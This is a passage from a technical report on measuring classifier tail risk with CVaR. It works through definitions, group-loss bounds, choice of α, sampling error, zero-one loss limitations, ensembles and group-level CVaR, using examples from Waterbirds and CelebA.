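The losses could be squared errors, (1 − p)², where p is the probability the classifier gives to the true class. The highest loss would then come from an image whose true class received a probability of 0.1. With two classes, the classifier gets an image wrong when p is below 0.5, so it misclassifies the last two images, whose losses are above 0.25. The mean loss is 0.169.

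The most direct definition of CVaR is the tail average. At α = 20%, the tail consists of the two highest losses, and CVaR is (0.81 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.65. At α = 25%, the tail should contain two and a half images, so the third-highest loss counts at half weight:

(0.81 + 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.16) / 2.5 = 0.552.

For n images, sort the losses so that ℓ₁ is the highest, and let k be αn rounded down to a whole number. Then

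CVaR_α = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_k + (αn − k) · ℓ_{k+1}) / (αn).

CVaR is also the highest average loss over all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the test set. For this to be exact, a subpopulation must be able to include part of an image. At α = 25%, a subpopulation of whole images would need at least three members, and its average could not exceed 0.487. Levy and colleagues allow for fractions by giving each image i a weight q_i:

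CVaR_α = max Σ_i q_i ℓ_i, where the weights add up to 1 and each lies between 0 and 1/(αn).

When each weight is capped, a weighted average is largest if the highest loss gets the full cap, then the next highest, and so on until the weights add up to 1. This selects the same images as the tail average. With ten images and α = 25%, the cap is 0.4, the three highest losses get weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the result is again 0.552.

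The formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev uses a threshold η:

CVaR_α = min_η { η + E[(loss − η)₊] / α }.

Here (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the images. The table shows the value of the expression in braces for several thresholds.

| Threshold η | α = 20% | α = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.845 | 0.676 |
| 0.09 | 0.685 | 0.566 |
| 0.16 | 0.650 | 0.552 |
| 0.30 | 0.650 | 0.580 |
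| 0.49 | 0.650 | 0.618 |
| 0.81 | 0.810 | 0.810 |

At α = 20%, every threshold from 0.16 to 0.49 gives the minimum. At α = 25%, only 0.16 does.

A short proof shows why the threshold formula agrees with the weighted average. For any threshold and any permitted weights,

Σ_i q_i ℓ_i = η + Σ_i q_i (ℓ_i − η) ≤ η + (1/(αn)) Σ_i (ℓ_i − η)₊.

The inequality holds because replacing negative differences with 0 and raising the other weights to the cap can only increase the sum. The expression is therefore at least as large as CVaR at every threshold η. When η is the lowest loss in the tail, such as 0.16 at α = 25%, the weights that maximize the average already give the full cap to images with higher losses and 0 to images with lower losses. An image with a loss of exactly η adds nothing to either sum, so the two sides are equal and the minimum is CVaR.

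For evaluation, sorting the losses is enough. The threshold formula is more useful for training and for analyzing sampling error, because it is an ordinary average over images once η is fixed.

### Comparison with value at risk

Here, VaR at level α is the smallest value v for which at least a share 1 − α of the losses are less than or equal to v. The table compares VaR with CVaR for the ten losses.

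| α | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 25% | 0.16 | 0.552 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.318 |

At α = 100%, CVaR is the mean loss, 0.169. As α falls, CVaR rises or stays the same, and it equals the highest loss on any single image once αn is 1 or less.

VaR marks where the tail begins, but it does not depend on how large the losses beyond that point are. VaR at 20% would still be 0.16 whether the two highest losses were both 0.17 or both 1, while CVaR would be 0.17 in the first case and 1 in the second. VaR can also jump after a small change in α. Lowering α from 20% to 19% raises VaR from 0.16 to 0.49, but raises CVaR only from 0.650 to 0.658.

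Rockafellar and Uryasev also object that the VaR of two combined portfolios can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. The same can happen when two classifiers are combined. Suppose each gives the true class a probability of 0.1 on two of ten images and 1 on the other eight, and they fail on different images. With squared error and α = 20%, each has a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 0.81. Averaging their probabilities gives the true class 0.55 on the four difficult images, so the combined classifier gets all ten right. Its CVaR is lower than theirs, at about 0.20, but its VaR is higher, also at about 0.20.

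Code that averages all losses at or above VaR can give the wrong CVaR. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) introduces CVaR as this average before turning to the threshold formula. The average and the formula agree for continuous losses. For the ten losses at α = 20%, however, the average includes 0.16 at full weight and gives 0.487 instead of 0.65. Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR gives the correct 0.65 at 20%, but it also gives 0.65 at 25%, where the CVaR is 0.552.

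### Two conventions for α

In this report, α is always the share of images kept, so the worst 5% is α = 0.05. Levy et al. and Mulumudi et al. use the same convention. Much of the literature instead labels CVaR by the share left out. Rockafellar and Uryasev write the worst 5% as β = 0.95 in the first paper and as α = 0.95 in the second. The second notation is still used, for example in *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026), but Mansouri's *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* uses τ for the share kept.

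Confusing the two conventions can make a classifier look much safer than it is. For the ten losses, CVaR over the worst 5% is 0.81, while CVaR over the worst 95% is 0.177, barely above the mean. A reported CVaR close to the average loss may indicate this mistake. Stating the level in words, as in "the worst 5% of images", avoids the problem.

### A bound on the loss of every group

CVaR at level α is at least as high as the mean loss of any group whose share of the test set is α or more. A low CVaR therefore rules out a high mean loss in every such group, even if nobody has labelled the groups.

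The proof uses the weighted form of the definition. Suppose a group has m images, where m ≥ αn. Its mean loss is a weighted average in which each member has weight 1/m and every other image has weight 0. These weights are permitted because 1/m is at most 1/(αn). CVaR is the highest weighted average under any permitted weights, so it is at least the group's mean loss.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) state the result with α equal to the share of the smallest group, so it covers all the groups at once. The groups may overlap, and the bound can hold at the same time for men, people with glasses and men with glasses, as long as each group is large enough. Zhai and colleagues also compare CVaR with the objective that Hashimoto and colleagues used. With matching settings, that objective also bounds the worst group, but it is never lower than CVaR, so CVaR gives the tighter bound.

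When the loss is squared error, a bound on a group's mean loss also bounds its error rate. A two-class classifier has a squared error of at least 0.25 on every image it misclassifies, so a group's error rate is at most four times its mean squared error. If CVaR at level α is 0.05, accuracy is at least 80% on every group with a share of α or more. If CVaR is 0.25 or more, this calculation gives no guarantee about accuracy.

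### When the bound is loose

The bound is exact when the worst group consists of the images with the highest losses. It is loose when high losses are spread over many groups. Suppose 10% of the Waterbirds test images have a loss of 0.64 and the rest have a loss of 0.04, so the mean loss is 0.10. If α is 11.1%, the share of test images that show waterbirds on land, CVaR is about 0.58.

If the high losses affect 10% of the images in every group, each group has a mean loss of 0.10, and CVaR is almost six times the loss of the worst group. If the high losses all fall on waterbirds over land, that group has a mean loss of 0.58 and the bound is exact. CVaR is the same in both cases because it depends only on the list of losses. A high CVaR therefore means that some images have high losses, whether or not those images belong to the same group or share a spurious attribute.

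The bound tends to be loosest for very small groups. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA test set, and each of the CelebA models described so far misclassifies at least 4% of the test images, more than four times as many as there are blond men. With squared error and α = 0.9%, the tail therefore contains only misclassified images, and CVaR is at least 0.25 even if the model classifies every blond man correctly.

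Mislabelled images can also make the bound loose, because a classifier that correctly identifies the object in such an image receives a high loss. Zhai and colleagues point out that such outliers are more common among the images with the highest loss than in the dataset as a whole.

### Choosing α

The proof is a reason to base α on the share of the smallest group that matters. For blond men in the CelebA test set, α should be about 0.9%, which gives a tail of 180 images. The two waterbird groups each make up 11.1% of the Waterbirds test set, so rounding α down to 11% gives a tail of about 637 images. Rounding up would put α slightly above each group's share, and the bound would no longer strictly apply.

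These shares are known only because both datasets have group labels. Without labels, a researcher can estimate the share from a small labelled sample or from knowledge of the population. If a hospital knows that about 3% of its patients have their X-rays taken lying down, α = 3% covers this group without anyone having to identify which images belong to it. The estimate should be low rather than high, since the bound holds for any group whose share is larger than α.

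If α is too high, CVaR can be low even when a classifier fails on every image in a small group. Suppose a classifier has a loss of 1 on every blond man in the CelebA test set and 0 on everyone else. CVaR at 5% averages the highest losses, which here cover about 998 images. Only 180 of those images have any loss, so CVaR is 0.18. For a group whose share w is smaller than α, a weaker bound still holds if losses cannot be negative. The group's mean loss is then at most α/w times CVaR. In this example α/w is about 5.5, so the bound is 1, which is the group's actual mean loss.

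If α is too low, the bound remains valid but is looser than necessary. At α = 0.9%, the Waterbirds tail would have only 52 images, and their average loss could be far above that of any group with 642 images.

The right α also depends on the mix of groups in the test set. In a Waterbirds test set of the same size but with the training proportions, α for waterbirds over land would be about 1.2%, and the tail would shrink to 68 images. Unlike worst-group accuracy, CVaR at a fixed α could change considerably with the mix. CVaR values are comparable only if they use the same α and come from test sets with a similar mix. Reporting CVaR at several levels makes the result less dependent on a single choice of α.

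### Sampling error

Only about αn images are in the tail, so the CVaR estimate is less certain than the mean loss on the same test set. Mansouri's paper on privacy treats αn as the effective sample size. If losses lie between 0 and 1, changing one image can change the sample CVaR by at most 1/(αn), or by 1 if αn is below 1. For the worst 0.9% of the CelebA test set, this limit is 0.0056, about 111 times the limit for the mean. Mansouri also shows that the worst-case estimation error is of the order of 1/√(αn) when no noise is added for privacy. Halving α therefore has the same effect on this rate as discarding half the test set.

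For a more concrete estimate, fix the threshold η at VaR. The threshold formula is then an ordinary average over images, and small errors in η have little effect because the formula is at its minimum. This gives the approximate standard error

SE ≈ √((s² + (1 − α) · d²) / (αn)),

where s is the standard deviation of the losses within the tail and d is the difference between CVaR and VaR. The approximation requires a reasonably large tail and a continuous spread of losses near VaR.

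Suppose the worst 0.9% of the CelebA test set has a CVaR of 0.70, a VaR of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.15 within the tail. The standard error of the CVaR is about 0.022, compared with 0.011 for the mean loss of a fixed group of 180 images with the same standard deviation. The CVaR has a larger error because another sample would contain a different number of difficult images, which would change where the tail begins.

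The sample CVaR is also too low on average, although Levy and colleagues show that this bias is at most of the order of 1/√(αn) when losses lie between 0 and 1. The bias arises because the threshold formula takes the minimum over all thresholds on the sample, which cannot be higher than the sample value at the true threshold.

Suppose 10% of a large population of images have a loss of 0.81 and the rest have a loss of 0.01, so the true CVaR at 10% is 0.81. A sample of ten images has a 35% chance of containing no high-loss image, in which case its CVaR is 0.01. Otherwise its CVaR is 0.81, so the expected CVaR is about 0.53. With 1,000 images, it rises to about 0.78. On average, sampling error therefore makes a classifier look better than it is when measured by CVaR, but worse when measured by worst-group accuracy.

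### Unbounded losses

Squared error cannot exceed 1, but cross-entropy has no upper limit. If a model assigns a probability of one in a million to an image's true class, the cross-entropy for that image is 13.8. With 180 images in the tail, that image contributes 0.077 to CVaR, compared with at most 0.0056 under squared error.

Mulumudi and colleagues analyse heavy-tailed losses, where extreme values are rare but common enough to affect averages. For one fixed model, their bound on the estimation error is proportional to 1/α, where α is the fraction of worst losses averaged. If the losses have finite variance, the bound shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of test images. Moving from the whole test set to the worst 0.9% multiplies this bound by 111. For bounded losses, the same change multiplies the 1/√(αn) rate by about 10.5.

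They also show that a single observation can change which model has the lowest sample CVaR, even if one model is clearly better in the population. They attribute this instability to tail scarcity, meaning that only a few observations determine the result. Such a reversal is unlikely, but under heavy tails it cannot be ruled out. The result does not carry over directly to squared error, which is one reason to prefer a bounded loss when comparing classifiers by CVaR.

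### A bootstrap interval

A bootstrap interval estimates the uncertainty by resampling the test set:

1. Draw n images at random from the n test images, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Sort the losses of the drawn images and calculate CVaR. The tail must be selected again each time, since keeping the original tail would ignore the uncertainty about where it begins.
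3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

For the ten losses at α = 20%, the bootstrap interval runs from 0.09 to 0.81. It covers most of the possible range because αn is only 2. Its upper end may still be too low, since no resample can contain a loss above 0.81. The same problem affects large test sets when α is so small that the tail contains only a few images. The bootstrap also does not remove the downward bias of CVaR.

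To compare two classifiers, a researcher should use the same resampled images for both and calculate the difference in CVaR for each resample. Both classifiers are then tested on the same mix of easy and difficult images, although their tails may contain different ones. If the test set includes several photographs of each person, the researcher should resample people rather than single photographs, because the losses on one person's photographs are likely to be similar.

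### Missing labels

A bootstrap interval does not account for images that were left out of the test set because their true labels are unknown. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri gives the example of a hospital that predicts complications but does not learn the outcome when patients later go elsewhere for care. If these patients differ from the rest, collecting more data in the same way will not correct the estimate.

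Missing labels can hide a large difference in CVaR between two classifiers. Suppose a quarter of all cases are labelled, and half of those labels are positive and half negative. A classifier that always predicts "negative" and one that always predicts "positive" then have the same error rate on the labelled cases. If every missing label is negative, CVaR of the zero-one loss over the worst half of all cases is 0.25 for the first classifier and 1 for the second. If every missing label is positive, the values are reversed. The labelled data are the same in both situations, so we cannot tell from them which classifier is better.

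Mansouri's method calculates the range of CVaR values that fit the data, given an assumed limit on how much the odds of each outcome differ between labelled and unlabelled cases. It also identifies which missing labels would narrow the range most. The researcher tested this on loan repayments by hiding known outcomes. Recovering about 16% of the hidden labels, in order of how much they were expected to narrow the range, removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity at a fixed loss threshold, compared with 16% when the same share was recovered at random.

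## Why CVaR of right-or-wrong errors only repeats accuracy

Most of the examples in the previous section used squared error. Since accuracy is based on zero-one loss, it may seem natural to calculate CVaR from that loss instead. For a classifier that gives each image one fixed label, the result contains no information beyond the error rate. If e is the share of images misclassified, then

CVaR_α = min(1, e/α).

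Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, using the weighted form of CVaR, which is the largest weighted average loss possible when the weights add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/(αn). The loss is 1 on a misclassified image and 0 on any other, so the weighted average equals the total weight on the misclassified images. There are en of these images, so their total weight can be at most en/(αn) = e/α, and it can never exceed 1. The weights can always reach the smaller of these two limits, so CVaR equals min(1, e/α).

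### Two classifiers with 95% accuracy

Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 290 of the 5,794 Waterbirds test images, for an accuracy of 95.0%. All of classifier A's errors are waterbirds over land, so its accuracy on that group is 54.8%. Classifier B spreads its errors in proportion to group size and scores about 95% on every group. Their worst-group accuracies differ by 40 points, but their CVaR values are the same at every level.

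| α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

CVaR still bounds the error rate of every group with a share of at least α, but average accuracy already implies this bound. For a group the size of waterbirds over land, which has 642 images, the bound is 45.2%. That is also the error rate the group would have if all 290 errors fell in it.

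When α is at or below the error rate, CVaR is always 1, so it is less informative than accuracy. For example, at α = 0.9%, the share of blond men in the CelebA test set, classifiers with 95% and 50% accuracy both have a CVaR of 1.

The classifier with the lowest error rate therefore also has the lowest CVaR. If its error rate is below α, only classifiers with the same error rate can match its CVaR. Otherwise, every classifier has a CVaR of 1, so CVaR cannot distinguish between them.

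### The result for other kinds of reweighting

CVaR is one of many measures that reweight the images to make the average loss as high as possible. Hu, Niu and colleagues had already proved a similar result for a broad family of these measures in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016). Let r_i ≥ 0 be the factor that multiplies the weight of image i, where the factors average 1. CVaR caps each factor at 1/α. Hu and colleagues instead require the f-divergence, which is the average of f(r_i) for some convex function f with f(1) = 0, to be at most a chosen limit δ > 0. The robust loss is the highest reweighted average loss that these conditions allow.

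Their theorem concerns zero-one loss. As long as the robust loss is below 1, one classifier has a lower robust loss than another exactly when it has a lower error rate. Once the robust loss reaches 1, it stays at 1 for all higher error rates. The theorem holds for both a finite set of images and the whole population.

The central step of the proof is to replace the factors of all misclassified images with their average, and to do the same for correctly classified images. This leaves the reweighted loss unchanged and, because f is convex, cannot raise the divergence. Two factors remain, and the conditions on them depend on the classifier only through e.

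With f(r) = (r − 1)², known as the Pearson divergence, the robust loss works out as

e + √(δ · e(1 − e)),

until it reaches 1. At δ = 0.5, both Waterbirds classifiers have a robust loss of 20.4%.

Zhai and colleagues note that CVaR is the limit of a sequence of such measures, but their direct proof is much shorter.

### Consequences for training

The theorem for zero-one loss does not cover the smooth losses used to train networks, so Hu and colleagues proved two further results. One assumes unlimited data, a differentiable f and a model that can represent any function. Under these assumptions, at least one solution of robust training with cross-entropy or several other common losses predicts the most probable label for every image, as ordinary training would.

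The other result covers finite data and realistic models with a single output score. Any solution where robust training can settle is one where ordinary training could also settle with a steeper loss, which gives difficult images more influence. Robust training may therefore make a network more sensitive to outliers without making its labels more robust.

In *Responsible AI (RAI) Games and Ensembles*, Gupta, Suggala and colleagues (2023) extended the result for unlimited data to two-class problems with several limits on the weights at once. They argue that robust objectives can still help when data are scarce, because ordinary training may fail to find the best classifier. These results rule out zero-one CVaR as evidence that training with CVaR has helped a classifier with fixed labels, but they do not show that such training is useless.

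### Using a graded loss

The identity requires every image to have a loss of exactly 0 or 1, so it need not hold for a graded loss such as squared error or cross-entropy. Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 5% of the images and give the true class a probability of 0.95 on the rest. On the misclassified images, the first gives the true class a probability of 0.45 and the second gives it 0.05. At α = 5%, both have a CVaR of 1 with zero-one loss, but with squared error the first has a CVaR of 0.30 and the second 0.90.

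A graded loss measures the confidence of the errors, but it does not distinguish errors concentrated in one group from errors spread over all groups. It also adds almost no information beyond accuracy if a network is almost certain about every image, because the squared errors are then all close to 0 or 1 and CVaR is again close to the smaller of 1 and e/α.

### Averaging several models

Zhai and colleagues keep zero-one loss but use several models. For each image, their classifier picks one model at random and outputs that model's prediction. The expected loss on an image is the probability of picking a model that misclassifies it, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. CVaR is the average of the highest expected losses.

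In their example, five models each have 90% accuracy, and at least four of them classify any given image correctly. Each model therefore misclassifies a different tenth of the images. If the classifier picks each model with equal probability, the expected loss is 0.2 on the half of the images that one model gets wrong and 0 on the other half.

| α | One model | Random choice among five |
|---|---|---|
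| 10% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At α = 10%, CVaR falls from 1 to 0.2 while average accuracy stays at 90%. Zhai and colleagues also prove that a randomized classifier never has a higher CVaR than a fixed classifier with the same average error. CVaR gives each of the n examples a weight of at most 1/(αn), so the randomized classifier's CVaR cannot exceed its average error divided by α. It also cannot exceed 1.

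Despite this improvement, a user who receives one label per image still gets about 10% wrong labels. But no image now has more than a 20% chance of being misclassified, whereas a single model misclassifies the same tenth of the images every time. Zhai and colleagues point out that people could exploit this randomness, for instance by applying for a credit card repeatedly until they get a favourable model.

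A majority vote would avoid the randomness and, in this example, classify every image correctly. But a vote gives each image one fixed label, so its CVaR again depends only on its error rate. It can also do worse than random choice. If three of five models misclassify an image, the expected loss is 0.6 under random choice and 1 under a vote. Gupta and colleagues show that, for two classes, the worst reweighted loss of the vote is at most twice that of the random choice.

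### Experiments with boosted models

Zhai and colleagues used boosting to find models that fail on different images. Boosting trains models one after another and gives more weight to images that earlier models got wrong. In their algorithm, α-AdaLPBoost, each additional failure multiplies an image's weight by a constant. After training, the algorithm minimizes CVaR on a validation set by choosing the probability of picking each model. Changing α requires only choosing these probabilities again.

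They tested the method on four datasets, with five runs on each:

| Dataset | Task | Models trained |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Predicting reoffending from tabular records | 100 |
| CelebA | Blond or other hair | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs in 10 classes | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs in 100 classes | 50 |

At small α, the boosted classifier had a much lower CVaR than a single model with ordinary training. At large α, the two had nearly the same CVaR, because the algorithm put almost all the probability on the first model, which had ordinary training. On the two CIFAR datasets, CVaR improved only slowly after about 30 models, and training that many took three to six times as long as ordinary training.

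Choosing among models at random should give some advantage at small α, since it spreads errors over more images even when it does not reduce their number. The experiments did not include a random choice among several ordinarily trained models, so they do not separate the effect of boosting from that of averaging. Zhai and colleagues also observed that their ensembles improved tail performance but lowered accuracy on the majority group.

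Gupta and colleagues later ran a more direct test by measuring the error rate on the worst class. Their method, RAI-FW, also builds an ensemble, usually of three to five models, but limits an f-divergence instead of using CVaR. Each cell gives the average and worst-class errors in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One small model, ERM | 11.4 / 27.0 | 27.1 / 66.0 |
| Small models, RAI-FW | 10.9 / 23.4 | 27.5 / 63.8 |
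| One larger model, ERM | 8.3 / 21.3 | 25.2 / 64.0 |
| Larger models, RAI-FW | 8.0 / 15.4 | 25.4 / 58.0 |

The ensembles reduced the worst-class error by 2 to 6 points with little change in the average. Because the groups here are the classes, the results do not show whether such ensembles help against a misleading background.

### Averaging within groups first

A third option is to average the zero-one loss within each group and then look for the worst groups. The resulting group error rates can take any value between 0 and 1, and they differ between classifiers A and B. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the tail of subgroup averages, which measures the risk to the worst-off subgroups, from the tail of single losses, which measures how common large errors are in the whole population.

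Hu and colleagues proposed a version of this remedy in which all images in a group must receive the same factor. With the Pearson divergence and a sufficiently small δ, the robust loss becomes

average error + √δ · (standard deviation of the group error rates),

where each group counts in proportion to its size. At δ = 0.5, classifier A now has a robust loss of 15.0% and classifier B one of 5.0%, compared with 20.4% for both when every image could have its own factor.

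Hu and colleagues also trained linear models with this objective. In one set of experiments, they merged each dataset's original classes into fewer classes and used the original classes as groups. For these experiments they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which f(r) = r log r, with δ = 0.5. Each cell gives the average error and the error under the worst permitted mix of groups, in per cent.

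| Dataset | Ordinary training | Reweighting single examples | Reweighting groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 19.0 / 35.6 | 20.6 / 37.8 | 23.3 / 31.1 |
| Satimage (satellite data) | 36.4 / 62.1 | 44.2 / 66.2 | 40.7 / 50.5 |
| Letter (printed letters) | 17.5 / 52.1 | 28.0 / 60.1 | 34.2 / 43.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 13.3 / 22.6 | 13.7 / 23.2 | 17.3 / 19.9 |

Reweighting single examples raised both the average error and the error under the worst mix on all four datasets. Reweighting groups reduced the error under the worst mix by 3 to 12 points but raised the average error, which almost doubled on Letter. Reweighting groups also requires someone to define them. Hu and colleagues suggest using classes, subcategories, or the time and place at which the data were collected.

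### Squared and logarithmic loss in the tail

Squared error and cross-entropy are the usual choices for a graded loss without groups. Both fall as the probability given to the true class rises, so with two classes they rank the images identically and give the same tail. They differ in how much each image in the tail contributes to CVaR.

Suppose the tail contains 100 images. Classifier C gives the true class a probability of 0.2 on all of them. Classifier D gives it 0.4 on 95 images and one in a billion on the other five.

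| CVaR | C | D | Contribution of D's five worst images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.64 | 0.39 | 13% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.61 | 1.91 | 54% |

D has the lower CVaR under squared error but the higher one under cross-entropy. The cross-entropy result depends on five images. If they are mislabeled, cross-entropy penalizes D mainly for being confident and correct.

Cross-entropy is also infinite when a program rounds the probability of the true class down to zero. Replacing zero with a small number avoids this, but CVaR then depends on the number chosen. The loss on such an image is 16.1 with a minimum probability of 10⁻⁷ and 34.5 with 10⁻¹⁵. Mulumudi and colleagues analyse a related correction for training, which cuts off losses above a certain level. They raise this level as the number of observations grows, so that the bias from the cut shrinks.

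Squared error is bounded and needs no such correction, but it barely distinguishes a probability of 0.01 from one in a billion, with losses of 0.98 and 1.00. Cross-entropy is more informative when that difference matters in practice and the labels are reliable. Squared error is the safer default for comparing image classifiers on test sets that may contain wrong labels.

### The reward for hedging

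The ordinary average of either loss is lowest when a classifier outputs the true probabilities. Löhr and colleagues prove that this is generally not true of CVaR. The threshold formula counts any loss below the threshold η as zero, so making a small loss smaller doesn't reduce CVaR. Moving probability from the likely class to the unlikely one can reduce CVaR, because it lowers the loss when the unlikely class is correct.

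Suppose a bird image is so blurred that 80% of images like it show waterbirds. With cross-entropy and a threshold of 0.5, the best probability to assign to "waterbird" is about 0.61. With squared error, it is about 0.65 at a threshold of 0.125 and exactly 0.5 at a threshold of 0.25.

A classifier that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on every image, and therefore a CVaR of 0.25 at every α. No two-class classifier with an error rate of α or more can have a lower CVaR, because its tail consists entirely of misclassified images, each with a loss of at least 0.25. At α = 5%, a classifier with 95% accuracy therefore cannot have a lower CVaR than one that has learned nothing. A low CVaR is evidence of a good classifier only if its accuracy is also high.

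## CVaR over groups and attributes

The tail of CVaR can consist of groups or combinations of attributes instead of single images. A researcher can average the losses within each group and then take the tail of the group averages. If the test data include attributes such as the place and date of each photograph, the researcher can instead estimate the expected loss for each combination of attributes and take the tail of those estimates.

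| What the tail contains | Question |
|---|---|
| Losses on single images | How bad are the worst individual predictions? |
| Average losses of groups | How badly off are the worst groups? |
| Expected losses given attributes | How high could the average loss be in a subpopulation of a given size that differs from the rest in these attributes? |

### CVaR over group losses

In *Fairness risk measures*, Williamson and Menon (2019) proposed minimizing the CVaR of the group losses to train classifiers that perform similarly on different groups of people. Ordinary training minimizes the average of the group losses, weighted by group size. The difference between the CVaR and this average measures how far the classifier is from equal performance, and it is zero when all groups have the same loss.

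Let L_g be the mean loss of group g and w_g its weight, where the weights add up to 1. Then

CVaR_α = max Σ_g q_g L_g, where the q_g add up to 1 and each lies between 0 and w_g/α.

With m equal groups, CVaR at level α is the average of the αm highest group losses. If αm is not a whole number, the last group in the tail gets only partial weight.

Suppose a classifier has error rates of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 10, 30 and 50% on ten groups of equal size. A second classifier has 50% error on one group and 7% on each of the other nine.

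| Measure | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error rate | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| CVaR at 50% | 19.8% | 15.6% |
| CVaR at 30% | 30.0% | 21.3% |
| CVaR at 20% | 40.0% | 28.5% |
| Error rate of the worst group | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Both classifiers have an average accuracy of 88.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 50%. CVaR at α = 20% separates them because the first classifier also has a 30% error rate on a second group. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) describes a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR of the group losses. With equal weights and the same α, this average is 25.7% for the first classifier and 19.9% for the second.

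CVaR equals the mean loss at α = 100% and the worst group's loss when α is small enough. Williamson and Menon connect these limits to two principles of justice. John Harsanyi's impartial observer judges a society by its average outcome, while John Rawls's maximin principle is to judge it by the position of the worst off.

They define α as the share left out of the average, but their formula for n equal groups averages the nα highest losses, which is correct only if α is the share included. For the first classifier at α = 0.8, the definition gives 40%, the average of the worst two groups, whereas the formula gives 13.6%, the average of the worst eight.

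Adding the standard deviation of the group losses to their mean penalizes unequal performance, but the sum can rise when a group improves. Suppose all ten groups have an error rate of 10%, and the rate in one group then falls to 0. The mean falls to 9%, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 3 points, so their sum rises from 10% to 12%. CVaR at 20% stays at 10%. Williamson and Menon also exclude this sum from their family of fairness measures. They say that it lacks convexity, but the property it lacks is monotonicity, which requires that a measure never rise if no group's loss rises.

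They tested CVaR training with linear classifiers on synthetic data and on the Adult dataset of personal records, where the groups were men and women. As they reduced α, the share kept, from 90% to 10%, accuracy fell, and so did the difference between the groups in the share of positive cases identified. The trade-off was about as good as that of an earlier method for fair training. But with two equally weighted groups, CVaR is the loss of the worse group whenever α is 50% or less, so the experiment provides little evidence about the benefit of averaging over several bad groups.

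### When the tail contains only one group

With four equal groups and a 5% tail, CVaR over groups equals the worst group's loss. Each group has a weight of 0.25, so q_g can be at most 0.25/0.05 = 5. Since the q_g add up to 1, the worst group can take all the weight. With m equal groups, CVaR equals the worst group's loss for any α up to 1/m, which is 25% for four groups.

In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) acknowledges this limit in an audit of Waterbirds. The audit measures information, meaning how well the data distinguish the effect of the label from that of the background, and takes CVaR of its inverse over the worst 5% of groups. With four equally weighted groups, the result depends only on the group with the least information, so the audit cannot show any benefit from tail averaging.

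The argument also applies to Loss-CVaR, the CVaR of the groups' mean cross-entropy. At 5% with four equal groups, Loss-CVaR is the highest mean cross-entropy of any group. That group may not be the one with the lowest accuracy, because a few very confident errors can give a group a higher mean cross-entropy than a group with more errors.

The weights matter when groups differ in size. The invented Waterbirds classifier from the first section has error rates of 1% on landbirds over land, 15% on landbirds over water, 40% on waterbirds over land and 5% on waterbirds over water. The table shows its CVaR over groups.

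| Weights | α = 5% | α = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Shares of the test set | 40.0% | 28.9% |
| Shares of the training set | 20.8% | 9.0% |

With training shares and α = 20%, for example, the CVaR is (1.17 × 40 + 3.84 × 15 + 14.99 × 5) / 20 ≈ 9.0%.

Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set, so if groups are weighted by their training shares, even a 5% tail consists mostly of landbirds on water. A CVaR over groups is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports both the weights and α.

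A low Loss-CVaR does not prove that a classifier uses the right features. In a synthetic experiment with many environments, Mansouri tested a classifier that used only a nuisance cue. The true label depended on the sum of this cue and a second signal, whose strength varied between environments. The classifier had an average accuracy of 94.5%, and its mean cross-entropy over the worst 5% of environments was 0.262, well below the 0.693 of a classifier that always gives both classes a probability of 0.5. Even where the second signal was strongest, the cue gave the right label about 89% of the time, so the worst 5% included no environment in which the cue was usually wrong.

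### Many small groups

CVaR over groups is most useful when there are many groups and each contains few images. Suppose ten groups all have a true error rate of 20%, and each measured rate has a standard error of 3 points. If the sampling error is normally distributed, the highest measured rate averages 24.6%, while CVaR at 30%, the mean of the three highest rates, averages 23.2%. Both are too high because they select groups with unlucky samples, but averaging three groups reduces the bias.

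NICO++ is a natural candidate for CVaR because it has up to 360 groups of about 49 test images each, so its worst-group accuracy may depend on a few images. With equal group weights, CVaR at 10% would average over up to 36 groups, or about 1,750 images. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) similarly replaces the largest performance gap over all groups with a less strict CVaR criterion in fairness audits.

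### Expected loss given attributes

Attributes such as age, location and date have no natural group boundaries, and combining several of them can produce thousands of groups with one image or none. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, avoid fixed groups. They collect the chosen attributes in a variable Z and define μ(Z) as the expected loss on images with those attributes. Their measure is

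W_α = CVaR_α of μ(Z).

This is the highest average loss in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data and differs from the rest only in its mix of attributes. The difficulty is that nobody observes μ(Z). Each image provides one loss, which may be far from the average for similar images. Li and colleagues estimate W_α in five steps:

1. Choose the attributes Z.
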